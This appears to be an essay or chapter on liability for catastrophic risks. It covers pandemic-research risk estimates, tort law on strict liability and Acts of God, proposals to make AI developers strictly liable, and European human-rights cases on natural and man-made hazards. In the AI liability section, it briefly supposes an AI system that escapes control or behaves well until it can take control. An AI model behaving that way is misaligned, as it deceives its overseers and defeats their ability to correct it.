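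Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, tried to estimate the danger in a 2014 article in the journal *mBio*. American records suggested about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of work in a high-containment laboratory. They multiplied this by the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, which they put at between 5% and 60%. The result was a chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each laboratory in each year. They thought such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The higher death toll is what would follow if a third of the world's 7 billion people caught the virus and 60% of them died, about the recorded death rate among people with bird flu. At the higher probability:

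0.1% × 2 million = 2,000 expected deaths

0.1% × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million expected deaths

Fouchier replied in 2015 that these accident figures came from laboratories with weaker precautions than the one in Rotterdam, where staff received flu vaccinations and worked under several extra layers of protection. After allowing for each precaution, Fouchier put the expected interval between accidents at more than 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby found this hard to believe, since it is over twice the age of the universe. Multiplying the small probabilities that each precaution fails gives the correct risk only if the failures are independent, and one careless worker or badly run laboratory can make several precautions fail at once.

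The chance that Fouchier's calculation is wrong matters far more than the figure it produces. Someone who gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise trusts Fouchier completely, should still expect 20 deaths a year from one laboratory. Other scientists, including Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, objected that nobody could put reliable numbers on either the risks or the benefits. That is a fair criticism of the precise estimates, but it applies equally to the claim that the benefits justify the risks.

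The research could still save more lives than it endangers. The flu pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, or 500,000 a year averaged over a century. If one laboratory's work reduced a natural toll of that size by 0.4%, it would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, matching the lower estimate. To match the upper estimate of 1.4 million, it would have to prevent nearly three times as many deaths as natural flu pandemics cause. The size of the benefit therefore matters as much as the probability of an accident, and there is little evidence for the benefit.

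Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, another epidemiologist, added an ethical argument in 2014. The Nuremberg Code, which set rules for experiments on people after the trials of Nazi doctors, allows dangerous research only when researchers can't get the expected benefits another way. Lipsitch and Galvani thought safer studies could provide most of what public health needs. So even if an experiment saved more lives than it took, it would be wrong to choose it over a safer one that saved nearly as many. Defenders of the dangerous experiments answer that safer studies can't show whether a virus that doesn't yet exist would spread. That's true, but it isn't clear how much that knowledge would help.

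An escaped virus would also endanger people who might never receive the vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its bird-flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. A research programme would be much easier to justify to the people it exposed if it lowered everyone's total risk of dying from flu. If it lowers the risk in rich countries and raises it in poorer ones, it resembles the eastward push, with the poorer countries in X's place.

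American policy has changed several times. In October 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review of such projects. In May 2024 it issued a broader policy that was to take effect a year later. Before it did, President Trump signed an order on 5 May 2025 that ended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. The order also directed agencies to suspend such work in the United States at least until a replacement policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write one and missed the deadline. Because federal funding rules don't cover privately funded research, the order also directed officials to propose a way to oversee it.

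## Acts of God and strict liability in tort law

Tort law decides when someone who harms another person has to pay for the loss. A family harmed by a factory may be able to sue its owner, but a family whose house is destroyed by a meteorite has nobody to sue and must rely on savings, insurance or the government. Defendants usually have to pay only if they were negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. For some dangerous activities, the law imposes strict liability, which means that defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

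Many disasters have both human and natural causes. A defendant whose dam fails in a storm may plead an Act of God as a defence, meaning an extraordinary natural event that no reasonable care could have guarded against. Judges ruling on this defence must decide when to attribute a harm to nature even though a person helped to cause it.

### Reservoirs, lakes and a paddling pool

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts loosely filled with soil and did not block them. In December, soon after the reservoir first filled, the water broke through the shafts into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine and did £937 of damage. Rylands had not known about the shafts, so Fletcher couldn't show that Rylands had been careless.

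In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held Rylands liable for water that escaped from his land into Fletcher's mine, even though he had not been negligent himself. Lord Cairns quoted Justice Blackburn's rule from the court below that anyone who, for their own purposes, brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Cairns said that if rain had collected naturally on Rylands's land and run down into the mine, Fletcher would have had no complaint and would have had to build his own barrier. Rylands had to pay because bringing in the water was a "non-natural" use of the land.

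The judges had good reason to worry about reservoirs. In a 2003 case reproduced on judy.legal, the House of Lords recalled that two dams had burst in the years before the decision, and that Cairns, then a barrister, had advised on compensation after the second, which killed about 240 people near Sheffield in 1864. But "non-natural" was never a precise term, and one later court applied it to a car with petrol in the tank.

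Blackburn had suggested that an Act of God might excuse the owner, and the Court of Appeal accepted that defence in *Nichols v Marsland* (1876). The defendant owned a series of ornamental lakes that had done no damage for many years. On 18 June 1872, after exceptionally heavy rain, the dams gave way and the water carried off several county bridges. A jury found that the owner had not been negligent and could not reasonably have anticipated such a flood. The county argued that the water already in the lakes must have helped to break the dams. The court held that the flood was "the last drop which makes the cup overflow" and therefore the sole cause in law.

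That metaphor doesn't answer the county's argument. A cup overflows only because it is already full, and the owner had filled it. The jury's finding that nobody could have foreseen the flood gave the court a better reason, but relying on it comes close to excusing the owner because he or she wasn't careless, which is no excuse under strict liability.

*Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway* (1917) narrowed the act of God defence. In 1908 a Scottish town buried a stream in a culvert to make a children's playground and built a paddling pool that blocked about half the flow. In August 1912 a violent storm flooded the road below. Water also collected behind the retaining wall of a railway cutting and brought the wall down, according to a summary of a companion case, *Glasgow and South-Western Railway v Greenock Corporation*. The House of Lords held that extraordinary floods are likely from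 time to time, and that whoever replaces a natural channel must make sure the new one can carry the water.

The two cases differ in how they treat rarity. In 1876 the court excused the owner because the storm was worse than anyone could have expected. In 1917 a rare storm did not excuse the town, because the old stream bed would have carried the water and the town had replaced it with something worse. The High Court of Australia was similarly strict in 1936, when it held that a prudent railway engineer would have allowed for a downpour as heavy as the one that had broken all local records.

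A Texas dispute involves the same question. On 4 July 2025 a flood on the Guadalupe River killed 25 campers and two counsellors at Camp Mystic, a Christian summer camp for girls. Families sued in November, alleging that the camp had put children in cabins it knew could flood and had no proper evacuation plan. A lawyer for the camp replied that the flood was unexpected and far larger than any previous flood in the area, and that there were no adequate warning systems. But the river had also flooded disastrously in 1932 and 1987, and at the nearby town of Hunt the water rose only about a foot above the 1932 record. Nobody accuses the camp of causing the flood, so the families have to prove negligence. If the camp should have prepared for a flood like that of 1932, the extra foot of water does not seem to excuse it.

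### Balloons, explosives and a leaking tank car

American courts often follow the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes judge-made law. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints the main provisions. Under section 519 of the *Restatement (Second)*, someone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity must pay for the harm it causes, even if they took the utmost care, provided it is the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities count.

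In 1990 the judge Richard Posner illustrated all six factors for strict liability with a case from 1822, in which a balloonist accidentally landed in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd rushing to help trampled the plants. The balloonist had not been careless but still had to pay for the damage.

| Factor in section 520 | The balloonist in New York |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Accidents were likely |
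| Harm likely to be great | The balloon could have hit the crowd |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Nobody could steer a balloon to an exact landing place |
| Not a common activity | Few people flew balloons |
| Unsuitable place | The city was densely populated |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Ballooning was only recreation |

Posner's case involved a railway tank car that leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, near Chicago. The clean-up cost the railway $981,022.75, which it wanted to recover from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Posner refused to allow this because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, and because hazardous chemicals could hardly avoid Chicago, one of the main hubs of the rail network. He wrote that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances.

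Explosives are the standard example of strict liability. In 1962, builders of a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage and wrecked it. New York's highest court decided in 1969 that the builders had to pay whether or not they had been careful. The court explained that the dispute was over whether the blaster or an innocent neighbour should bear the cost, not whether to ban blasting.

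Section 522 of the *Restatement (Second)* largely does away with the Act of God defence for abnormally dangerous activities. Strict liability still applies when the harm is caused by an unexpected force of nature, an animal, or another person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct. If a court considered the lakes that flooded in 1872 abnormally dangerous, their owner would have to pay for the bridges however rare the storm. Not every American court has gone so far. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts excused the owner of a dike that had failed in the great hurricane of 1938.

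The *Restatement (Third)* replaced the six factors with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Simons (2009) explains in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* that the Restatement's drafters deliberately dropped the activity's value to the community from the test. A valuable activity can endanger its neighbours as much as a frivolous one.

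The newer Restatement also has a general rule for forces of nature, which limits a defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct a basis for liability. Liability probably covers harm from a dam that bursts in a storm, since storms are a large part of what makes dams dangerous, but a dam that bursts because a meteorite hits it is a harder case.

### Hazardous waste and nuclear power

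Legislators have also restricted the defence. CERCLA, a 1980 American law that makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste, allows the defence only when an Act of God was the sole cause of the release. The U.S. Code's *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability* defines an Act of God as an exceptional natural event whose effects nobody could have prevented "by the exercise of due care or foresight".

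A company that stores poison where hurricanes are common will struggle to meet either condition. Preti Flaherty (2018), a law firm, discussed whether the defence would protect companies after storms hit contaminated sites, including one that held mill waste containing dioxins. According to an undated LexBlog article, no defendant in a reported case had ever succeeded with the defence under CERCLA, or under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which uses the same definition. As storms become heavier, it will also be harder to call any one of them exceptional.

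The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 made the operators of nuclear plants strictly liable, but excused them for damage from a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" unless national law said otherwise. Revisions agreed in 1997 for Vienna and 2004 for Paris removed the defence for natural disasters, though both treaties still excuse operators for damage from war or insurrection. The Paris revision came into force in January 2022.

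Under the revised treaties, a nuclear operator can escape liability for damage caused by an army's attack but not by an earthquake. Lawmakers seem to have based this distinction on which dangers an operator should plan for, not simply on whether people or nature caused the harm. An operator can build away from a fault line and raise a sea wall, but can't be expected to defeat an invasion.

Japanese law had a similar exception for exceptional natural disasters when the tsunami struck Fukushima in 2011. The government declined to apply it, and the operator, TEPCO, has since paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation. After oleum gas leaked from a factory in Delhi in 1985, India's Supreme Court removed every exception for hazardous industries, ruling that a company may run a dangerous business for profit only if it bears the cost of any accident.

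None of these laws implies that a death is worse when people cause it. Ordinary damages depend on what the victim lost, and a court doesn't raise them just because a company caused the loss. Punitive damages, which American courts can add for outrageous conduct, depend on how badly the defendant behaved. Tort law thus separates how bad the harm was from how wrong the conduct was. Strict liability doesn't fit neatly into either category, because someone who has to pay for damaging a neighbour's wall by blasting may have done nothing wrong.

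### Fletcher's theory of reciprocal risks

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, George Fletcher (1972) argued that a victim has a right to compensation for harm from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" than any the victim creates for the defendant. Fletcher called such risks nonreciprocal. This was his answer to why a blaster should pay for harm even after taking care, and it has influenced legal scholars ever since.

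Fletcher brought negligence and strict liability under a single principle, that people should recover for harm when the person who caused it exposed them to more risk than they imposed in return. A pilot endangers the people below, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot, so if a plane falls on a house, the householder should recover without proving carelessness. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so after a collision one has to show that the other flew carelessly. Drivers likewise have to accept the ordinary risks of driving, but a drunk driver exposes other drivers to more risk than they impose in return.

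The legal scholar George Fletcher thought Rylands had to pay because his neighbours were miners who didn't keep reservoirs. In a textile district full of mills and dams, neighbours would all have risked flooding one another, and he thought strict liability would then have made little sense.

Fletcher also applied the theory to a storm. In 1910 the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered the case of a captain who had kept a ship tied to someone else's dock for two days because sailing would have been foolhardy. The waves drove the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably but made the ship's owner pay. The storm was natural, but the captain had moved part of the loss from the ship to the dock, much as a country that deflects an asteroid may move the danger to its neighbour. Simons notes that American law usually doesn't require people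 to pay when they sacrifice another's property to save the public rather than for private gain.

Even when a risk is nonreciprocal, the person who created it may have an excuse, such as that they could not have known about it. Fletcher (1986) later restated the theory as these two principles, nonreciprocal risk and excuse. Together they can explain *Nichols v Marsland*. The lakes endangered the people downstream, who created no comparable danger for the owner, so the county had a claim. But if the flood was unforeseeable, it would have been unfair to single out the owner to bear the loss.

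The theory resembles Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks and, like that idea, doesn't apply to harm from nature alone.

Its main weakness is that the answer can depend on how one describes the activities. A cyclist and a lorry driver both use the road, but the lorry puts the cyclist in far more danger than the bicycle puts the lorry driver. Critics add that it may matter more which of the two could have avoided the accident, or who gained from the risk. It also isn't obvious why the family of a miner who drowns in textile country should lose its claim because the miner's employer also kept a dam.

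Simons finds the same difficulty with the argument about benefits. The *Restatement (Third)* partly justifies strict liability on the ground that some activities benefit only a few people. But blasting lowers the cost of buildings for everyone. Owning a dog mostly benefits the owner, yet in about half of American states the owner isn't strictly liable for the dog's first bite. Simons is even more critical of the drafters' claim that a blaster is almost the only cause of the damage, because most accidents happen when two activities meet, and the neighbour whose garage is damaged also chose to put it there.

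### The economic account

Economists ask which rule will most reduce the total cost of accidents and their prevention. A negligence rule already gives people a reason to take care. If a filter costs $100,000 and prevents $7 million of expected harm, owners who leave it out are negligent and will have to pay, at least if the victims can prove what happened. But a careful owner pays nothing for the harm that remains, so he has no financial reason to ask whether the activity is worth doing.

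In an invented example, a demolition firm can use explosives or a wrecking ball, and takes every reasonable precaution with either.

| | Explosives | Wrecking ball |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before any damages | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm to neighbours | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected profit under negligence | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected profit under strict liability | −$10,000 | $15,000 |

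A demolition firm chooses explosives under negligence, even though they do more harm than they are worth, but chooses the wrecking ball under strict liability. Posner used this reasoning in the acrylonitrile case, where he thought that changing the route or the chemical would achieve little, while taking more care would achieve a great deal.

The Harvard economist and law professor Steven Shavell (2024) argues that the same logic should cover common dangerous activities. He says American courts have made a serious policy mistake by exempting them, because an activity can be both common and very harmful. In an earlier version of the paper, Shavell (2018) found that no other country he examined limits strict liability in this way. The economic account therefore differs from Fletcher's. If everyone in a town sets off explosives, Fletcher would leave the losses with the victims because the risks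 are reciprocal, whereas Shavell would make everyone pay for the harm they cause so that they set off fewer.

The economic case for an Act of God defence is mixed. Liability for damage from an unforeseeable storm won't make a landowner build a stronger dam, but it might discourage the landowner from keeping a lake above a village. Courts would also not have to decide how rare a storm was. However, liability in effect makes the landowner the neighbours' insurer, and the neighbours may be able to insure their own houses more cheaply.

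### Should AI developers be strictly liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks AI developers should pay for the harm their systems do even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. His summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two gaps in current American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages. Negligence is especially hard to prove when nobody, including the developer, knows how to make a system reliably safe.

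Fletcher's theory supports the proposal for bystanders. Someone who has never used an AI system imposes no risk on a developer comparable to that of an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes control. Users are in a different position, because under the *Restatement (Third)*, people who approach a dangerous activity for their own benefit lose the protection of strict liability. If a zoo's tiger escapes and bites a neighbour, the zoo is strictly liable, but a visitor bitten by the tiger has to prove negligence. Rival developers, like two pilots in the same airspace, impose risks on each other, but this doesn't cancel out their risks to everyone else.

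AI may not meet the existing test, however. More than a billion people use it, so a judge might say that it is in common usage. Weil can answer that very few companies train the most advanced models. But the *Restatement (Third)* says that a single company's power lines could count as common usage if they ran through the whole community. A judge who follows it could treat AI the same way, and this seems to be the strongest legal objection. Shavell would reply that the objection exposes a fault in the test.

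Section 522 makes a defendant liable for harm caused by other people's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct, but it doesn't mention deliberate wrongdoing. If a terrorist uses an AI model to design a weapon that kills people, the developer will argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. A court could reply that misuse is one of the main risks that make such a model dangerous.

Another objection comes from economics. Developers can't charge for all the good their systems do, such as discoveries that other companies copy. If they have to pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, they may build too little. Governments could address this by rewarding the benefits separately, as they do with research grants, while still making companies pay for accidents.

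Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung accept that tort law has a role, but mainly to fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without having to pay for them. Liability also lets the developer, who usually knows most about a model, choose the cheapest way to make it safer. But a regulator can stop a release before anyone gets hurt, which matters more when the possible harm is worse.

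So far, lawmakers have moved cautiously. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show that the product was defective, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts may presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

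In the United States, people harmed by AI systems still depend largely on ordinary state law. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to people other than users when an AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, but the bill did not pass that year. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal law that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones.

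### When there is nobody left to sue

The threat of damages can't deter a company from causing human extinction, because no claimants or courts would be left. A company would run out of money to pay damages well before losses reached that scale. If a statistical life is worth $7 million, the deaths of eight billion people are a loss of $56 quadrillion, about 500 times what the world economy produces in a year.

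Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets releases a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected harm is 8,000 deaths, or $56 billion at $7 million per life. Even if a court could collect afterwards, the company could lose at most its assets, so its expected loss is at most $100,000. The owners would also die, which gives them a reason to be careful, but their lives are a tiny part of the total harm.

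Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes to bring the payment forward. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that shows it could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. If the model above has a 10% chance of causing such an accident first, the sum that makes the company face the full expected harm is:

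$56 billion ÷ 0.1 = $560 billion

The company would then have a financial reason to reduce the risk of extinction while there are still people to compensate. The solution is clever, but every number in the calculation can be disputed. Estimates of extinction risk from AI differ by factors of thousands, so the award would differ by as much. A jury would have to choose an estimate after hearing experts who disagree.

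The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages will seldom be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of harm, a court might therefore allow only about $9 billion in punitive damages. The company's expected payment for the risk of extinction would be $900 million, less than 2% of the harm it should pay for. A statute could give companies clearer warning of larger awards, but the Court might still strike those awards down.

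Weil concedes that companies might work hard to prevent the small accidents that trigger damages without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That condition helps, but courts would have to judge what would have made an unprecedented disaster less likely. It also does nothing about a system that behaves well until it can take control, because there would be no earlier accident to sue over.

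Compulsory insurance addresses the shortage of money. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk in which Weil was to describe a version that requires developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. An insurer that stands to lose billions has a reason to inspect a model before its release and to charge more for a riskier one. American nuclear operators already have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion after an accident. The operators owe nothing beyond that amount, and Congress decides what to do for the victims.

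Insurers may not want this business. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. Many states also forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to change those rules before insurance could pay Weil's awards.

Even a willing insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since it would never have to pay a claim. Its premiums would reflect only the accidents it expects to survive, plus any punitive damages that follow from them.

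A court can sometimes order people to stop a dangerous activity before it does any harm, but the claimants have to prove the danger, which was an obstacle for those who sued to stop particle colliders. Another option is to charge developers a fee for the risk before they release a model. For the one-in-a-million model, the fee would be $56 billion. The government would first have to settle on a probability, which a developer could challenge in court.

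## What human-rights courts require of states

A government that licenses a dangerous activity, or ignores a warning about it, may also be held responsible for the resulting harm. In Europe, victims can complain that the state violated their right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 restricts killing by the state, but the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, has held that it also obliges states to take appropriate steps to protect life. Lawyers call this a positive obligation because it requires the state to act. The court applies it to natural hazards as well as dangerous activities, so it has had to decide whether a state owes people more protection from a rubbish tip than from a mudslide.

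### A rubbish tip in Istanbul

In the early 1970s, Istanbul began dumping household waste on a hillside at Ümraniye, about 3.5 km from the nearest built-up area. Slums later grew up around the tip, and in 1988 Maşallah Öneryıldız built a house there without permission. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), experts reported in May 1991 that the tip had no system to prevent explosions of methane from the rotting waste, and that there were homes 50 metres away. A national environment office urged the city to fix the problems. The city council opposed this, and in 1992 it also opposed a local mayor's request to close the tip temporarily. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and waste slid down the slope and buried about ten homes, killing 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

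Turkey argued that states need not take preventive measures unless a danger is immediate. The court answered that the risk had existed long before the experts described it and could only have grown while the tip continued to operate in the same way. Almost two years passed between the experts' report and the explosion, so a risk can be "immediate" in the court's sense without being about to cause harm. The court held that officials knew or ought to have known of the danger and therefore had to act, especially as the authorities had set up the tip themselves.

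The government also argued that moving the tip and rehousing thousands of people would have been expensive and taken years. The court agreed that it must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on a state. But it thought a gas-extraction system could have been effective without diverting too much public money.

Turkey's last defence was that Öneryıldız had knowingly chosen to live illegally beside a rubbish tip. A committee of Turkish experts had also assigned a quarter of the liability to the residents. The court rejected the defence because the authorities had tolerated the slums, taxed the residents and charged them for public services, and could not show that anyone had told them about the risks. It added that even a proper warning would not have been enough without practical measures. The court gave little weight to any consent the residents had shown by staying, which seems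 right for people who could afford few other places to live.

The state's response to the deaths also violated Article 2. A Turkish criminal court had convicted two mayors of neglecting their duties and given them suspended fines worth about €9.70, but it had not ruled on their responsibility for the deaths.

### Mudslides in the Caucasus

Tyrnauz, a Russian town of about 25,000 people near Mount Elbrus, has had mudslides almost every year since records began in 1937. In August 1999 one badly damaged the dam that was meant to hold back the mud. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the regional authorities then received these warnings:

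- In August 1999 the Mountain Institute, a state agency, asked for emergency repairs and an early-warning system.
- In January 2000 it wrote that rebuilding the dam seemed unfeasible for the time being, so observation posts were the only way to avoid casualties.
- In March the head of the district asked for money for emergency work on the dam and warned of possible "record losses".
- On 7 July the institute asked again for the observation posts.

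The authorities did none of this. Late on 18 July, mud flooded part of the town. Residents saw no barriers or warnings and returned home the next morning. At 1 p.m. a stronger mudslide destroyed the dam and part of a nine-storey block of flats. Vladimir Budayev died there after staying behind to help his wife's parents escape. The official death toll was eight, though the applicants said another 19 people were missing.

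In paragraph 135 of its judgment, the court said that judges should leave authorities some latitude, which it calls a margin of appreciation, because authorities have limited resources and must choose between priorities. It said this consideration deserves even greater weight in emergency relief for "a meteorological event, which is as such beyond human control" than in the regulation of dangerous human activities. In paragraph 137 it added that a state's duty depends on where a threat comes from and how far people can reduce it. The duty applies to a natural hazard that is imminent and clearly identifiable, especially one that keeps returning to an inhabited place.

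Russia violated the right to life even with this extra latitude. Its officials could have repaired the dam, posted observers or found some other solution, but they "ended up by taking no measures at all".

The natural origin of the mudslides made more difference to the claims for lost property. In the Turkish case, the European Court of Human Rights had held that the state must do as much to protect people's homes from the tip as to protect their lives. In *Budayeva*, it held that natural disasters "do not call for the same extent of State involvement" and found no violation of the right to property. It also had other reasons for this finding. A Russian court had found that the mud flowed at 2,000 cubic metres a second, four times what the dam could hold, so an intact dam might not have saved the flats. A warning would have let people escape but would not have saved the flats either. The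 state had also given the victims free housing or money for it, plus an allowance of about €530.

Victims of a natural disaster have particular difficulty proving their case. Russian courts had dismissed the residents' claims because they could not show how much worse the state's negligence had made a disaster that would have happened anyway. Only an expert inquiry with access to official information could have established this, and prosecutors had decided within weeks not to open a criminal investigation. The human-rights court held that this failure to investigate was a second violation of the right to life.

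### A reservoir and an earthquake

Many disasters have both natural and human causes. On 7 August 2001, a month's rain fell in one day near Vladivostok, and the operators of the Pionerskoye reservoir had to release water at up to 167 cubic metres a second. The river below was full of bushes, rubbish and old cars. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), the head of the company that ran the reservoir had warned two years earlier that such a release could flood an area where more than 5,000 people lived. After that warning, the city's emergency commission asked for a channel that could carry at least 30 to 40 cubic metres a second, although the dam's spillways could discharge 400.

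The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the operators had to release the water because the dam might otherwise have broken. It still held Russia responsible, because operating a large reservoir in a region of typhoons is a dangerous industrial activity and the authorities should have prepared for sudden releases whatever the weather. This resembles the House of Lords' reasoning about the paddling pool at Greenock. The court also found a violation of the right to property, which it had not found in *Budayeva*.

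One applicant had escaped through chest-deep water with her 21-month-old son. Although the applicants survived, the court found that Russia had violated the right to life of those the flood had endangered. It said that states must be able to punish those responsible when a dangerous activity kills people or puts them at mortal risk. This is close to the philosophers' claim that a risk can wrong someone it never injures, although these applicants had been through an actual flood.

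An earthquake on 17 August 1999 killed 17,480 people in north-western Turkey, according to official statistics. In the town of Çınarcık, 195 of them died on two housing estates. Experts who examined the rubble found mussel shells in the concrete, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *M. Özel and Others v. Turkey* (2015). The builders had used unwashed sea sand, and its salt had corroded the steel. Samples from one block had half the strength they should have had, and the builders had added an extra storey. In 1994 the town council had raised the permitted height to six storeys, after the mayor proposed legalising blocks that had been built illegally.

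The court said that states have no control over earthquakes and can only reduce their effects, for example through planning and building control. The local authorities had known about the danger, and it seemed established that they had failed to inspect the buildings properly. But the families had missed a six-month deadline, so the court could rule only on what happened after the deaths, not on whether Turkey should have prevented them. *ECHR fines Turkey over collapse of buildings in 1999 quake* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the criminal case lasted more than 12 years and convicted two of five defendants, while the other three avoided conviction because the time limit for prosecuting them had expired.

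| Case | Danger | Deaths | Failure to protect life | Response afterwards | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Öneryıldız* (2004) | Methane at a public rubbish tip | 39 | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| *Budayeva* (2008) | Mudslides past a damaged dam | 8 | Violation | Violation | No violation |
| *Kolyadenko* (2012) | Release from a reservoir in extreme rain | The applicants survived | Violation | Violation | Violation |
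| *M. Özel* (2015) | Earthquake and badly built flats | 195 | Complaint too late | Violation | Inadmissible |

States don't always lose right-to-life cases. Turkish Minute's *ECtHR rules no violation of right to life in 2011 Turkey earthquake* describes a later case about a hotel that collapsed in the city of Van. The victims' relatives had already received compensation and wanted officials prosecuted, but the court unanimously found no violation of the right to life.

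### Knowledge, control and cost

In all these cases, the duty to protect life depends mainly on what officials knew, what they could have done and how much it would have cost. A human cause isn't enough by itself to create that duty. In 1998 the court rejected a complaint from a woman who had developed leukaemia as a child and whose father had served near British nuclear tests in the 1950s. It held that the state would have had to act only if the information available at the time had suggested that his exposure endangered her health.

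A risk's human origin often matters because officials know more about the risk and have more control over it. A city that runs a rubbish tip can hardly claim not to know what is in it, and it can close the tip, but it has no such control over a mountain.

Testing whether human origin matters in its own right requires a natural hazard that is as easy to control as the one at Ümraniye. Lake Nyos in Cameroon is close to that. Volcanic carbon dioxide builds up in its deep water, and in 1986 a sudden release killed about 1,700 people. Engineers have since installed pipes that let the gas out gradually, much as a gas-extraction system could have done at Ümraniye. A European state that knew about such a lake and refused to pay for a pipe could not say that the danger was beyond human control, so the court would have little reason to give it extra latitude. The only remaining difference would be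 that Istanbul had created its own hazard. The court treated that as an additional reason to act, but it has never had to say how much it would count for alone.

### Heat waves and many emitters

Heat waves are natural hazards that greenhouse gas emissions make more frequent and severe, and no single emitter is responsible for them. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are at particular risk in extreme heat, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (April 2024), the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that the country had violated the right to respect for private and family life. The court said this right includes protection from the serious effects of climate change on people's lives and health. It did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the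 right to life.

Switzerland pointed out that it produces only about 0.1% of the world's emissions. The court replied that each state is responsible for its own share. The women did not have to prove that the harm would not have occurred without Switzerland's failures, only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing it. There is a good argument for holding small emitters responsible. If a thousand emitters each caused a thousandth of the warming and could all use Switzerland's excuse, nobody would be responsible for any of it. But Swiss cuts alone would change the temperature too little for anyone to notice, so it is hard to see how they meet the court's own test of a real prospect of reducing the harm.

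The court gave states less freedom over whether to set adequate climate targets than over how to meet them. Switzerland had missed its 2020 target and had not worked out how much more it could emit. The dissenting judge, Tim Eicke, thought the majority had gone beyond what the court could legitimately do, and both chambers of the Swiss parliament objected to the ruling.

A state facing a purely natural heat wave might have to warn people and open cooled public buildings, just as the authorities in Tyrnauz should have posted observers. Because human emissions make heat waves worse, a state must also reduce its own contribution to them.

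The International Court of Justice, which advises the United Nations on law and settles disputes between states, reached a similar conclusion in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, led the campaign for the opinion. The judges unanimously held that customary international law obliges every state to use all means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state can break this duty by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing companies to look for them. It acts unlawfully if it fails to take the care that its knowledge and resources allow, not simply by emitting greenhouse gases. The required care depends on the probability and severity of the harm.

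A state that breaks the duty may have to pay for the damage if the victim can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. Scientists can often estimate how much climate change contributed to a heat wave, but tracing a particular death to one country's emissions is much harder. The opinion is not binding, although other courts can rely on it.

### Obstacles to a case about extinction

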